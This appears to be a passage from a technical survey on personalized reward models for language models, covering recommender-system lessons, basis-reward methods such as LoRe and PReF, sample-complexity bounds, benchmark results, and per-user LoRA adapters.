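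The opposite failure is a vector that memorizes a few pairs. Suppose the reward is the dot product of the response features and a freely learned vector of 4,096 numbers, and a person has made 19 comparisons. If the feature differences between the paired responses are linearly independent, some vector fits all 19 choices, even if the person tossed a coin each time. Scaling that vector up then pushes the training loss towards zero. The sign of memorization is near-perfect accuracy on the person's training pairs with held-out accuracy no better than the population model's.

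Too little data per user can make personalization harmful. Chen, Rege and colleagues found in simulations that PAL with several prototypes did worse than a single shared reward when each user had few comparisons. On TL;DR, Dong and colleagues' learned vectors scored 57% with 1,000 comparisons, below the population model's 59%, but with 35,000 comparisons they scored 68% and the population model scored 64%. Low held-out accuracy could also mean that the vectors had barely trained, and checking accuracy on the training pairs is the only way to distinguish this from a lack of data.

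An encoder can also respond to a user's first few comparisons and then hardly change the user's vector as more arrive. To check, developers can compute an unseen user's vector from two comparisons, then from five, ten and twenty, and measure how far it moves relative to the distance between different users' vectors. The vector may stop moving because the encoder has already captured the user's taste. In that case, different users should have clearly different vectors, and each user's vector should predict their held-out choices better than anyone else's does. If the vectors all stay close to the average and accuracy is flat from two comparisons to twenty, the encoder isn't making use of the extra data.

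## What recommender systems teach about sparse individual data

Film and music services faced sparse individual data long before anyone trained reward models for language models. A viewer rates a few dozen films out of thousands, and the service has to predict the rest. The usual solution is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from the choices of people who agreed with them before. If two viewers liked and disliked the same ten films, one viewer's opinion of an eleventh is evidence of what the other will think of it. The method needs only a record of who liked which films, without any description of the films themselves.

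### Factorizing the table of users and items

Matrix factorization expresses this idea as P = WR, with a few weights for each user in W and the same number of values for each item in R. Suppose films A, B and C have the values (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). A user with weights 0.5 and 1 gives them scores of 1, 2 and 1.5. Suppose all we know about someone else is that they score B above A. Their second weight must be larger than their first, so they also score B above C. Because the films' values are learned from everyone's choices, one comparison by this person can determine another they never made.

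A low-rank model has far fewer unknowns than the full table of ratings. One dataset in *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) has a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people, which fill 4% of the table. With ten numbers for each person and each film, the model has about 99,000 unknowns instead of 23.6 million.

For comparisons, the probability that user i prefers item j to item k is σ(P_ij − P_ik), the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate row of scores for each user. Park and colleagues alternate between holding R fixed to fit each user's weights in W, a small problem that uses only that user's comparisons, and holding W fixed to fit R using everyone's comparisons. Comparisons seem to work nearly as well as ratings. On a smaller film dataset, a method given the size of each rating difference predicted no better than one given only which film the person had rated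 higher.

### What the recovery results assume

Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, proved that this kind of method can recover the whole table from a small share of the comparisons. They minimize the logistic loss plus a penalty on the table's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This penalty favours low rank, and the nuclear norm is much easier to optimize than the rank itself. If the table has rank r, the squared error falls in proportion to r d log d / n, where n is the total number of comparisons and d is the average of the number of users and the number of items.

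The proof assumes that the table is low-rank, or close to it, and that no score is much larger than the rest. If one person has a strong opinion about one item and nobody else does, random comparisons will almost certainly miss it. The proof also assumes that users and pairs of items come up independently at random. Lu and Negahban left to future work the case where some items come up far more often than others.

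Park and colleagues relax the last assumption slightly. No combination of user and item may come up more than a constant multiple of the average. They then show that each user has to supply about

r × (1 + items / users)

comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and that no method can succeed with substantially fewer. With rank 5 and as many items as users, this comes to 10. With ten times as many items as users, it comes to 55.

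Conversations with a chatbot violate these assumptions. In PRISM, people judge responses to their own prompts, so most user-item combinations can never occur. If each person makes n comparisons and every comparison involves two new responses, there are 2n items per user, and the requirement in the formula becomes r × (1 + 2n). This grows at least twice as fast as the data, so collecting more comparisons of this kind never provides enough to fill in the table.

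### Which lessons carry over

Recommender systems commonly fit the average before estimating how an individual differs from it. A model of film ratings, for example, first estimates how well people like a film in general and how generously the user rates, then estimates the user's particular tastes. When the data are comparisons, the user's generosity cancels, leaving a population score plus a personal correction. This approach carries over well to reward models because much of what anyone chooses is predictable from what others choose, as the majority votes in TL;DR showed.

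The correction should also be smaller for people with less data. A fixed penalty on the size of the user's weights does this because only the loss grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose the population model predicts a 50% chance that a user will prefer a long answer to a short one, and someone picks the long one every time. With a penalty of u²/2 on that person's weight u for length, two choices raise the predicted probability to 66%, and twenty raise it to 89%.

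This lesson also applies here, but two design choices can undo it. The first is how each person's loss is weighted. Bose and colleagues divide it by the person's number of comparisons, so that everyone counts equally in training. They use no such penalty, but if they added one, this division would give 60% in both cases. The second is what the weights represent. If they produce the entire score, shrinking them to zero leaves a person with no preferences, whereas if they only correct an average score, shrinking them to zero leaves the person with the average preferences.

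A recommender that learns a separate entry for each item needs different people to judge the same items, because an item with only one judge provides no information about anyone else. A model that reads the text doesn't need strict overlap, because it can learn from judgments of similar responses. Shared items are still worth collecting, because they help to measure disagreement and to separate differences in people's tastes from differences in the topics they judged.

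The most neglected lesson is to compare against a good version of the most-popular baseline, which recommends the same items to everyone. Park and colleagues tested a global ranking that gives each film one score for all users. The evaluation scores below measure how well each method ordered a user's remaining films. They give the most credit for the top of a list of ten, and a perfect order scores 1.

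| Dataset | Ratings per user | Global ranking | Personalized ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 20 | 0.750 | 0.731 |
| MovieLens 1M | 50 | 0.750 | 0.771 |
| MovieLens 1M | 100 | 0.748 | 0.790 |
| Netflix | 20 | 0.761 | 0.713 |
| Netflix | 50 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Netflix | 100 | 0.766 | 0.801 |

With 20 ratings per user, the global ranking did better than the personalized method, perhaps partly because the method's penalty pulls users towards zero rather than towards the average. Twenty ratings yield up to 190 comparisons, ten times as many as the median PRISM participant supplied, although much of their information overlaps. Two earlier personalized methods, CofiRank and Local Collaborative Ranking, did worse than the global ranking in every test that Park and colleagues ran, even with 100 ratings per user.

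Those two methods might have done better with more tuning, and so might baselines. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) returned to MovieLens 10M, on which researchers had reported five years of improvements over matrix factorization. Plain matrix factorization, when carefully set up, beat the reported results of every newer method. Weak baselines could also make per-user reward models look better than they are. In the PRISM study by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, a stronger population model helped far more than personal information did. Researchers could have mistaken that improvement for a benefit of personalization if they had tested a per-user model against the weaker population model.

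### When every response is new

A film service can wait for a new film to gather ratings, but a chatbot writes a new response nearly every time, and usually only one person sees it. There are also too many possible responses to list in a table in advance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and texts of 2,048 tokens, both at the low end of the ranges that Bose and colleagues give, the number of possible texts has more than 9,000 digits. R therefore has to be a function of the text.

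The drawback of this change is that the model has to detect what people will like about a response from its text alone. In an item table, a film's values can reflect whatever its viewers responded to, even if nobody could name it. A new response has had no readers, so a quality that the language model doesn't detect can't affect the response's score.

### A graph of users and responses

*CoPL* uses collaborative filtering to model users and a language model to process the text. Its 10,000 simulated users each judge 8 or 16 pairs, drawn at random from a set of 25,993. With eight judgments each, any two users have only about a 1 in 400 chance of sharing a pair, so comparing users directly would rarely work. But each user shares a pair with about 25 others, each of whom shares a pair with about 25 more, and *CoPL* uses these indirect links.

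The first step is to build a graph with a node for every user and every response. An edge connects a user to each response they judged, and the edge's type shows whether they chose or rejected that response.

The model then gives every node a random vector of 512 numbers and updates it in four rounds of message passing. In each round, a user's new vector combines their current one with messages from the responses they chose and the responses they rejected, with different weight matrices for each kind. Each response's vector changes in the same way, using messages from the users who judged it. After two rounds, a user's vector depends on the people who judged the same responses. After four, it also depends on people who judged the same responses as those people.

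The score is the dot product of the final user and response vectors, and training minimizes the usual logistic loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. This is still matrix factorization, except that the model computes W and R from the graph instead of fitting each row and column freely.

A new response has no node, so the next step keeps only the user vectors and trains a reward model that takes text as input. A small gating network uses the user's vector to pick one of eight LoRA adapters, and the model adds that adapter's update to the update from a ninth adapter that all users share. The vector is used only for this choice and isn't fed to the model as a token. The way users are grouped by adapter can differ between layers.

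Placing a new user requires no further training. The method finds neighbours, meaning existing users who chose at least one of the same responses, and calculates how probable the new user's choices are under each neighbour's predicted scores. The new user's vector is a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors. The weights strongly favour the best matches, since an advantage of 0.1 in log-probability makes a neighbour's weight about four times as large. If nobody else had judged any of the same responses, the new user would have no neighbours and the method could not place them.

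The researchers tested the reward model on pairs of responses outside the common set. These are the accuracies with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where each user judged exactly 8 pairs (two groups) or 16 pairs (four groups):

| Method | Two groups, seen users | Two groups, unseen users | Four groups, seen users | Four groups, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 61.8% | 62.8% | 56.2% | 55.7% |
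| Free vectors | 61.5% | 61.7% | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| Bank of ten vectors | 61.4% | 62.3% | 56.8% | 56.0% |
| VPL | 61.1% | 60.8% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| PAL | 60.0% | 59.8% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 61.6% |
| Separate model for each true group | 64.5% | 64.7% | 61.5% | 61.3% |

With two groups, the population model beat all four earlier per-user methods on seen users. In this version of the data, unlike the original UF-P-2, the groups agree on about half of the pairs. The population model scored 74.5% on pairs where the groups agreed and 49.9% where they disagreed. VPL scored 50.3% on the disagreements, so it had learned almost nothing about individuals from eight judgments per person. On unseen users, CoPL beat the population model by only 1.1 points, which could be chance with 100 such users. With four groups it led by about 6 points, which is too large to be chance.

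Almost all of the gain with four groups comes from the graph. Replacing its user vectors with freely learned ones lowered accuracy on seen users from 62.6% to 56.8%, while replacing the eight adapters with a soft token lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. For unseen users, the weighted average of neighbours scored 61.6%, compared with 59.2% for fitting a new vector to the person's 16 judgments by gradient descent.

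These users suit collaborative filtering unusually well. They share only two or four distinct tastes and never choose carelessly, so each user has thousands of perfect matches. Real people have mixed and unsteady tastes, so their matches would be only approximate, and it is unknown how much of the 6 points would remain.

Another of the study's results, a drop in accuracy on new responses, matters more for real data. The graph model, which can score only responses already in the graph, predicted held-out choices with 85% accuracy for two groups and 90% for four. On new responses, the reward model's accuracy was 64% and 63%, close to that of separate models given each user's true group. The method had largely identified users' preferences, and the bottleneck was the language model's ability to evaluate new text. The researchers suspect that their models were too small to detect subtle differences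 between responses.

### A new user as a mixture of earlier users

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had language models generate designs for mobile app screens, and 20 participants each judged the same 600 pairs of designs. On average, any two participants agreed on 62% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

The method represents a new user as a set of weights over the earlier participants, who play the role of the basis rewards. The weights start out equal. After each choice, Bayes' rule raises the weights of participants who would probably have chosen the same way. For example, if one participant would have made the new user's choice with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4, the first participant's weight doubles relative to the second's. The system selects up to eight comparisons with the highest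 expected information. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds the 100 most similar pairs in its records and averages the participants' judgments of them, weighted by similarity and by the user's weights.

Peng and colleagues held out each participant in turn and tested the predictions on screens absent from the training data. After eight comparisons, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
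|---|---|
| Mixture of earlier users | 62.1% |
| Collaborative filtering on image features | 59.8% |
| Tuning all parameters on the eight choices | 59.0% |
| Tuning a low-rank adapter on the eight choices | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with a written summary of the person's taste | 58.0% |
| Pretrained screen evaluator, not adapted | 56.5% |

The mixture scored 2.2 points higher than collaborative filtering, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.8. But it scored 61.1% with equal weights, before the new user had made any choices. The user's eight comparisons added 0.9 points, or about 22 of the 2,400 test judgments. Most of the lead therefore comes from a better population model, so the result is poor evidence that mixing earlier users captures individual taste better than a fitted vector does.

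The population part could also be improved. The majority vote on a pair matched about 70% of the participants' choices, although including each person's own vote slightly inflates that figure. As with CoPL, much of the loss seems to come from extending judgments to unfamiliar items. The method also depends on everyone having judged the same pairs, and Peng and colleagues note that real users may have judged hardly any pairs in common.

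In a later test with 12 new people, the system chose among 16 generated screens for each request, and participants preferred its choices in 60% of comparisons. When a language model chose from the same screens using the person's written description of their taste, its choices were preferred in 51%. None of the competing systems used the mixture with equal weights, so the experiment can't show whether people liked the screens because the system had learned their own taste or what most people like.

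## Building each person's reward from shared components

The factorization P = WR carries over to new text once a function φ (phi) takes the place of the table R. The function reads a prompt x and a response y and returns the response's scores on K basis rewards, and a person's own reward is a weighted sum of these scores:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

All users share φ, and only the K user weights in w_u belong to user u. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that this person chooses response a over response b is then:

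σ(w_u · (φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)))

Suppose there are two basis rewards, response A scores (2, 0) on them and response B scores (0, 1). Three users with different weights would judge the pair as follows:

| User weights | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

### Fitting the weights and the components together

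Nobody knows the weights or the basis rewards in advance, so training looks for both at once. It minimizes the logistic loss over everyone's comparisons:

loss = sum of log(1 + exp(−w_u · Δ)), where Δ = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)

Suppose the first user in the table picks B. The model gave that choice a probability of 0.20, so its error is 0.80. Gradient descent moves the user's weights in the direction 0.80 × Δ = (−1.6, 0.8), which lowers the first weight and raises the second. The same step raises B's scores and lowers A's in proportion to the user's weights, by 0.64 on the first basis reward for every 0.16 on the second. A basis reward therefore learns mostly from the users who weight it heavily.

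If φ is fixed, finding one person's weights is ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns. This problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Fitting φ and the weights together is not convex, and the step for each depends on the current value of the other, so the result can depend on where training starts. For example, if the weights all start near zero, the comparisons hardly change φ at first.

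### LoRe, PReF and reward features

Three groups proposed this model independently at about the same time. Bose and colleagues call their version LoRe. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues call theirs PReF (*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 2025). Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues call the basis rewards "reward features" (*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, 2025). The versions differ mainly in how much of the language model they train and which weights they allow on the basis rewards.

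| | LoRe | PReF | Reward features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the text | Pretrained reward model, frozen | Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, trained | Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters, trained |
| Shared part to learn | Linear map from 4,096 numbers to K scores | Network with K outputs | Whole model with K outputs |
| User weights | Non-negative, adding up to one | Any sign, with a penalty on their size | Any sign |
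| To learn for a new user | Weights only | Weights only, with a penalty on their size | Weights only |

LoRe has the fewest trainable parameters of the three. The frozen reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and a population model of this kind would need one set of 4,096 final weights to turn them into a score. LoRe learns K such sets, one for each basis reward, and averages them using a person's user weights to get that person's final weights. With ten basis rewards and 1,000 users, it has 50,960 trainable parameters, compared with about 2.4 million for the version of VPL that Bose and colleagues tested. However, LoRe can't respond to any quality of a response that isn't reflected in the frozen model's numbers. Bose and colleagues note that φ could also be a small nonlinear network, or that training could adjust the language model with LoRA, but they used the linear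 map in all their experiments.

PReF addresses the dependence on the starting point by initializing training with a singular value decomposition. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the choices in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses, and the decomposition finds the low-rank table closest to it. Suppose two users always choose the first response and two others always choose the second. With +1 for the first response and −1 for the second, a single component reproduces the whole table, with a weight of +1 for the first two users and −1 for the others. Training then adjusts the components and weights to minimize the logistic loss. Without this initialization, accuracy varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

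The initialization relies on different people having judged the same pairs. In PRISM, people judged responses to their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate additional users until each prompt had 50 judgments. Their PRISM results are therefore mostly about simulated users.

PReF also adds a penalty on the squared size of the user weights. Doubling φ and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that one or the other tended to grow very large in training. Removing the penalty also made the results less stable. In principle, though, penalizing only the weights doesn't fix the scale, since training can keep shrinking them and enlarging φ to match. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by penalizing the size of the combined result, which is each user's final set of weights.

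Barreto and colleagues trained the whole language model on comparisons labelled with the person who made them, and tested whether those labels matter. As a baseline, they took an ordinary population model and refitted only its last layer to ten comparisons from each new user. The refitted model did no better than the unchanged one, while reward features predicted about 70% of the simulated users' choices. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without telling people apart can't capture how they differ. The test also favoured reward features because they had only 32 weights to estimate from ten comparisons, while the refitted layer had 1,024.

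### Signed and non-negative weights

LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. In the example, if the first weight is w, the gap between A and B is 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1. This ranges from −1 to 2, so the probability of choosing A is between 0.27 and 0.88. These weights therefore can't represent the third user in the table, who chooses A with probability 0.18.

An extra basis reward solves the problem. If a third basis reward scores B 1.5 higher than A, a user who puts all their weight on it chooses A with probability 0.18. More generally, for any given set of users, K + 1 basis rewards with weights constrained as in LoRe can reproduce any user rewards that K basis rewards with signed weights can.

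Eldagla and colleagues saw this in a test with 60 simulated users, many of whom had opposed tastes. With one basis reward, LoRe was right 51% of the time because all users had to share the same ranking. A model with signed weights scored 89%. LoRe also scored 89% with two basis rewards, since one could be the reverse of the other.

Restricting weights to non-negative values has an advantage too, because it preserves any preference that all the basis rewards share. If every basis reward scores true answers above false ones, non-negative weights can't produce a reward that prefers false answers. With signed weights, a few odd choices by one person could reverse a widely shared preference in that person's reward. This seems to be rare when there is enough data. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single basis reward with signed weights, and the weight was negative in only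 13 of 1,000 cases.

Because the weights must add up to one, LoRe also can't represent differences in how consistently people choose. Someone with the first user's tastes but steadier judgment might have weights of (1.6, 0.4) and choose A with probability 0.94, but LoRe has to give both people the same weights. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the model predicts A for both, but its predicted probability of A will be too low for the steadier person or too high for the first user.

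### The components are not unique

Suppose the first basis reward in the example measures conciseness and the second measures warmth. Replacing them with their sum and their difference changes A's scores from (2, 0) to (2, 2) and B's from (0, 1) to (1, −1). If the first user's weights change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.3), the rewards are still 1.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The other users' weights can change in the same way, leaving every prediction unchanged.

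This works for any invertible matrix M. Multiplying φ by M and every user's weights by the transposed inverse of M leaves all the rewards the same:

(M⁻ᵀ w_u) · (M φ(x, y)) = w_u · φ(x, y)

No amount of data can show which version is right, because they all predict the same choices. This makes it risky to name a basis reward "conciseness" and then read a person's weight on it as their liking for concise answers. In the original version, the first two users have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on conciseness. In the new version, the second user's weights are (0.5, −0.3), and both users have a weight of 0.5 on the first basis reward, which now stands for being both concise and warm, even though they still disagree about which response is better.

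Constraints on the weights rule out some versions of the basis rewards. PReF penalizes large weights, but rotating the basis rewards and weights together changes neither the penalty nor the predictions. LoRe's constraint rules out more versions, because most changes would make some weights negative, but more than one can remain. If the only users are the two with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the model could instead use each user's own reward as a basis reward, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The ambiguity shrinks if some users care about only one basis reward.

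Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to label their basis rewards. For each basis reward, they showed GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and asked for a description, which produced labels such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Several labels resembled the traits they had given their simulated users. Such a label can accurately describe the responses at either end of a basis reward's scale, but the fitting procedure chose that basis reward from many that would have predicted equally well.

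A safer way to find out whether someone likes concise answers is to compare their total rewards for a short and a long version of the same answer, because this comparison gives the same result in every version of the model. Eldagla and colleagues likewise interpret only each user's complete reward and the reward that the population shares. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handwritten features for agreed qualities such as safety and factuality. Training doesn't change these features, so they would keep their meaning, but a person's weight on one of them would still be ambiguous if the learned features could reproduce that feature.

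### What the theory promises

More data can mean more people or more comparisons from each person. Barreto and colleagues analysed the difference for a model that has already been chosen and is then tested on m people with n comparisons each. With the loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average loss in this sample differs from the average loss in the whole population by at most:

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm (V_within / n + V_between))]

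The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and g is log(2/δ). V_within measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much people's average losses differ. Adding people reduces the effect of both terms, while collecting more comparisons from the same people reduces only the effect of V_within.

As an illustration, let V_within be 0.04, V_between 0.01 and δ 5%:

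| People | Comparisons per person | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. Spreading the same 1,000 comparisons over 1,000 people helps far more than collecting unlimited comparisons from the original 100.

The result assumes that the training users are a random sample of the people the model will serve. When Barreto and colleagues drew the training users from a different distribution than the test users, both reward features and the population model became less accurate, but the population model lost more accuracy. A second version of the bound covers models fitted to the data and adds a term for how many different models the training could have produced. Their general limit on that term grows with the number of possible prompts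 and responses, so it is far too large to be useful for language models. The theory therefore gives a reason to recruit more people but doesn't show how many are enough.

It also can't mean that one comparison per person is the best design for a per-user model, because a single choice reveals almost nothing about someone's weights. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, address this part of the problem. They ask how much reward a person loses because the policy was trained on an estimate of their reward. Leaving out constants and a regularization term, the loss is at most:

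C × √(K × S / (mn) + (K + log m) / n)

C is larger when the comparisons don't cover the kinds of responses that the best policy would write. S measures the size of the model. For a linear map like LoRe's, S is roughly the number of parameters, which is about 51,000 with 4,096 input numbers, ten basis rewards and 1,000 users. Fitting 4,096 separate weights for each user would raise S to 4.1 million.

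The first term divides S by the total number of comparisons, so everyone's data help to learn the shared part. The second divides by the number of comparisons per person, so adding people can't reduce it. The first term can't fall below about K²/n however many people join, because each new person adds K weights to S. Park, Liu and colleagues also prove that in the hardest cases no method's loss can fall faster than √(K/n). Halving this part of the loss takes four times as many comparisons from each person.

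The two results are compatible because they measure different errors. Barreto and colleagues measure how well the average loss in a sample represents the population, which depends mainly on how many people are in the sample. Park, Liu and colleagues also include the error in each person's own weights. Once the basis rewards are known, only that person's comparisons can reduce this error.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Everyone's true reward must be an exact weighted sum of the same K basis rewards. People's weights must also be spread fairly evenly over all K dimensions, so if only five people in a thousand care about some quality, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. Finally, any two sets of basis rewards that fit almost equally well must be nearly the same apart from a rotation. The bound applies to the reward that a policy earns, so it doesn't translate directly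 into held-out pairwise accuracy.

### Results on simulated users

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM with 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen users. For each prompt, a user compared the responses they scored highest and lowest among the eight available. Seen users supplied 45 comparisons and unseen users supplied nine, and the test used 1,000 new prompts. These are the accuracies on unseen users:

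| Users | Population model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Moderately diverse | 87.2% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Least diverse | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

For very diverse users, LoRe made about half as many errors as the population model. The population model also did well, partly because the response that one reward model ranks last of eight is rarely the one that another ranks first.

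PersonalLLM suits any method that assumes basis rewards, and LoRe most of all, because its simulated users weight ten reward models the way LoRe weights its basis rewards, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The unseen users are new mixtures of the same ten models. LoRe still had to learn the ten models' scores from its frozen inputs, but the result can't show whether real people's preferences have this form.

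Barreto and colleagues ran a harder test on the same data. They treated each of the ten reward models as a user, trained on nine of them and adapted to the tenth with 50 comparisons. This is harder because the tenth need not be a weighted sum of the other nine. Reward features matched or beat the population model in most cases, both on PersonalLLM and on a similar test with eight reward models and UltraFeedback. The researchers had kept only pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, so the advantage would probably be smaller on unfiltered pairs.

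The main experiment used 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, and their choices followed from the sum of these likes and dislikes. Barreto and colleagues trained the model on 60 users and tested it on 500 new ones. Accuracy was 71% with ten comparisons from each new user, 77% with 30 and 79% with 90. It also rose as the number of training users went from 20 to 100, as the theory predicts. These users' rewards are again weighted sums of shared features, but here the weights can be negative and the model had to find the features itself.

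Shenfeld and colleagues built less convenient users by having a language model play 84 people, each with two traits such as a liking for short or formal answers. Nothing forces these judgments to follow a weighted sum, although two separate traits come close to one. PReF needed only five answers from a new user to beat a population model, and about 25 times fewer answers than a separate model for each user to reach the same performance. Its lead over other per-user methods was less consistent:

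| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

Shenfeld and colleagues describe these figures in one place as win rates for the responses and in another as a measure of how well the reward model predicts choices, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how accurate each one is. PReF chooses which pairs to ask each new user about, which gives it an advantage over methods that learn from random pairs.

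The ranking of VPL and PAL changes from one study to the next. VPL nearly matches PReF here but does no better than a population model on very diverse PersonalLLM users. Barreto and colleagues compared reward features with the result VPL's developers had reported for seen users on UltraFeedback, and the two were nearly equal, at 61.6% and 61.5%. Much of the advantage of weighted sums over other per-user methods may therefore depend on the data and on who ran the baseline.

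### Results on TL;DR

The TL;DR labelers are real people, so their choices don't have to fit a weighted sum. Bose and colleagues divided 40 of them into 20 seen and 20 unseen users. They fitted each unseen user's weights to 50 comparisons. The accuracies on unseen users were:

| Comparisons per seen user | Population model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
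| 150 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |

LoRe did best both times, but its lead over the population model fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each seen user supplied 50 more comparisons. Results varied by a little over one point between runs. With 100 comparisons from each of 20 people, the population model had to fit 4,096 weights to 2,000 choices, so it was probably short of data. About 40,000 comparisons from the same 20 people were available for training, but Bose and colleagues don't report how the lead changes when the models use more of them. The learned user vectors that Dong and colleagues tested kept a lead with far more data, but that data came from only five labelers.

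LoRe's accuracy on unseen users rose as they supplied more comparisons, so their individual weights contributed something. Giving every user the average weights and measuring the drop in accuracy would show how much, but Bose and colleagues don't report this test. Peng and colleagues ran a similar one with equal weights. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's reported accuracies on real preference data, and LoRe's developers told them that a fault in the released code had affected the published figures.

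## Giving each user a low-rank adapter

Basis rewards can only reflect the qualities that the shared function φ captures. Training a separate adapter for each person removes this limit by changing the model that processes the text, but it requires fitting far more parameters from that person's comparisons.

### A frozen matrix plus two thin ones

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output Wx. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two trained matrices:

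W' = W + (α / r) B A

If W is a d_out × d_in matrix, then A is r × d_in and B is d_out × r. The rank r is small, such as 8, and α is a fixed number that scales the update. *Small Is Enough* (2026), a study of rewriting text in a person's own style, trains and stores only A and B for each user.

Each row of A measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, and the adapter adds the corresponding column of B to the output in proportion to that match. Suppose r and α are both 1, A is the row (1, −1) and B is the column (0, 2). The input (3, 1) gives Ax = 2, so the adapter adds (0, 4) to the output. The input (1, 1) gives Ax = 0, so the adapter adds nothing. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the frozen one.

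After training, developers can add the update to W, so the adapter adds no computation when the model runs. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) does this with an adapter trained on everyone's data, before personalizing the model. Merging is less useful for one person's adapter, because the merged model suits only that person.

### What an adapter can change, and what it costs

A user may dislike answers that begin by restating the question. If the 4,096 numbers from LoRe's frozen model don't reflect whether an answer does this, no user weights can express the dislike. An adapter can change the earlier layers so that restating the question affects the score.

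A user vector that enters as soft tokens is less limited than user weights because every layer can respond to it. But the shared weights determine the response, so the vector can only bring out behaviour they already support. In the first layer, for example, a soft token takes some of the attention (the weights the layer uses to combine information from different tokens), but the rest is still divided among the words in the same proportions. An adapter on the matrices that compute attention can change those proportions directly.

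In a 32-layer model with rank-8 adapters on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices per layer, each user's adapters have 4.2 million parameters. Each of the 64 adapted matrices has a pair of thin matrices with 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the frozen matrix.

| Stored for each person | Numbers | Size at 16 bits each | One million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 14,000 TB |
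| Own A and own B | 4.2 million | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Own A, with B shared | 2.1 million | 4.2 MB | 4.2 TB |
| Eight user weights | 8 | 16 bytes | 16 MB |

A large service can store 8.4 TB of adapters. Running them may be harder, because scoring one response for ten people means running the model ten times, whereas LoRe runs it once and applies ten sets of weights. The most serious problem is the lack of data from each user. An adapter has 4.2 million numbers, about a hundred times as many as ten soft tokens, and the median PRISM participant's 19 comparisons were already too few for those tokens.

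### Sharing one of the two matrices

Independent adapters have only the frozen model in common, so one person's comparisons do nothing to improve another person's adapter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, let all users share B and give each user i their own second matrix:

Δ_i = B W_i

Here Δ_i is the user's update, B has k columns, and W_i has k rows and replaces A. Every user's update moves the output in the same k directions, but the input patterns that cause the movement differ between users.

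Sharing B limits the rank of all the updates together. Placed side by side, they form one wide matrix:

[Δ_1, Δ_2, …, Δ_N] = B [W_1, W_2, …, W_N]

Every column of this matrix is a weighted sum of the k columns of B, so its rank is at most k, however many users there are. With independent adapters, each new user can raise the rank by k until it reaches the number of rows. At rank 32 with 4,096 rows, 128 users can reach that limit.

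This constraint is much weaker than sharing k basis rewards. Suppose k is 1 and two users have unrelated rows w_1 and w_2. Their updates, placed side by side, form a matrix of rank one, but neither is a multiple of the other, so the two users' rewards can change in unrelated ways. Flattening each update into a row, as in the matrix of users described at the start, would give a matrix of rank two. The two ranks are equal if each W_i has a single column. W_i then holds only k numbers, and the update is a weighted sum of k shared vectors, as in LoRe.

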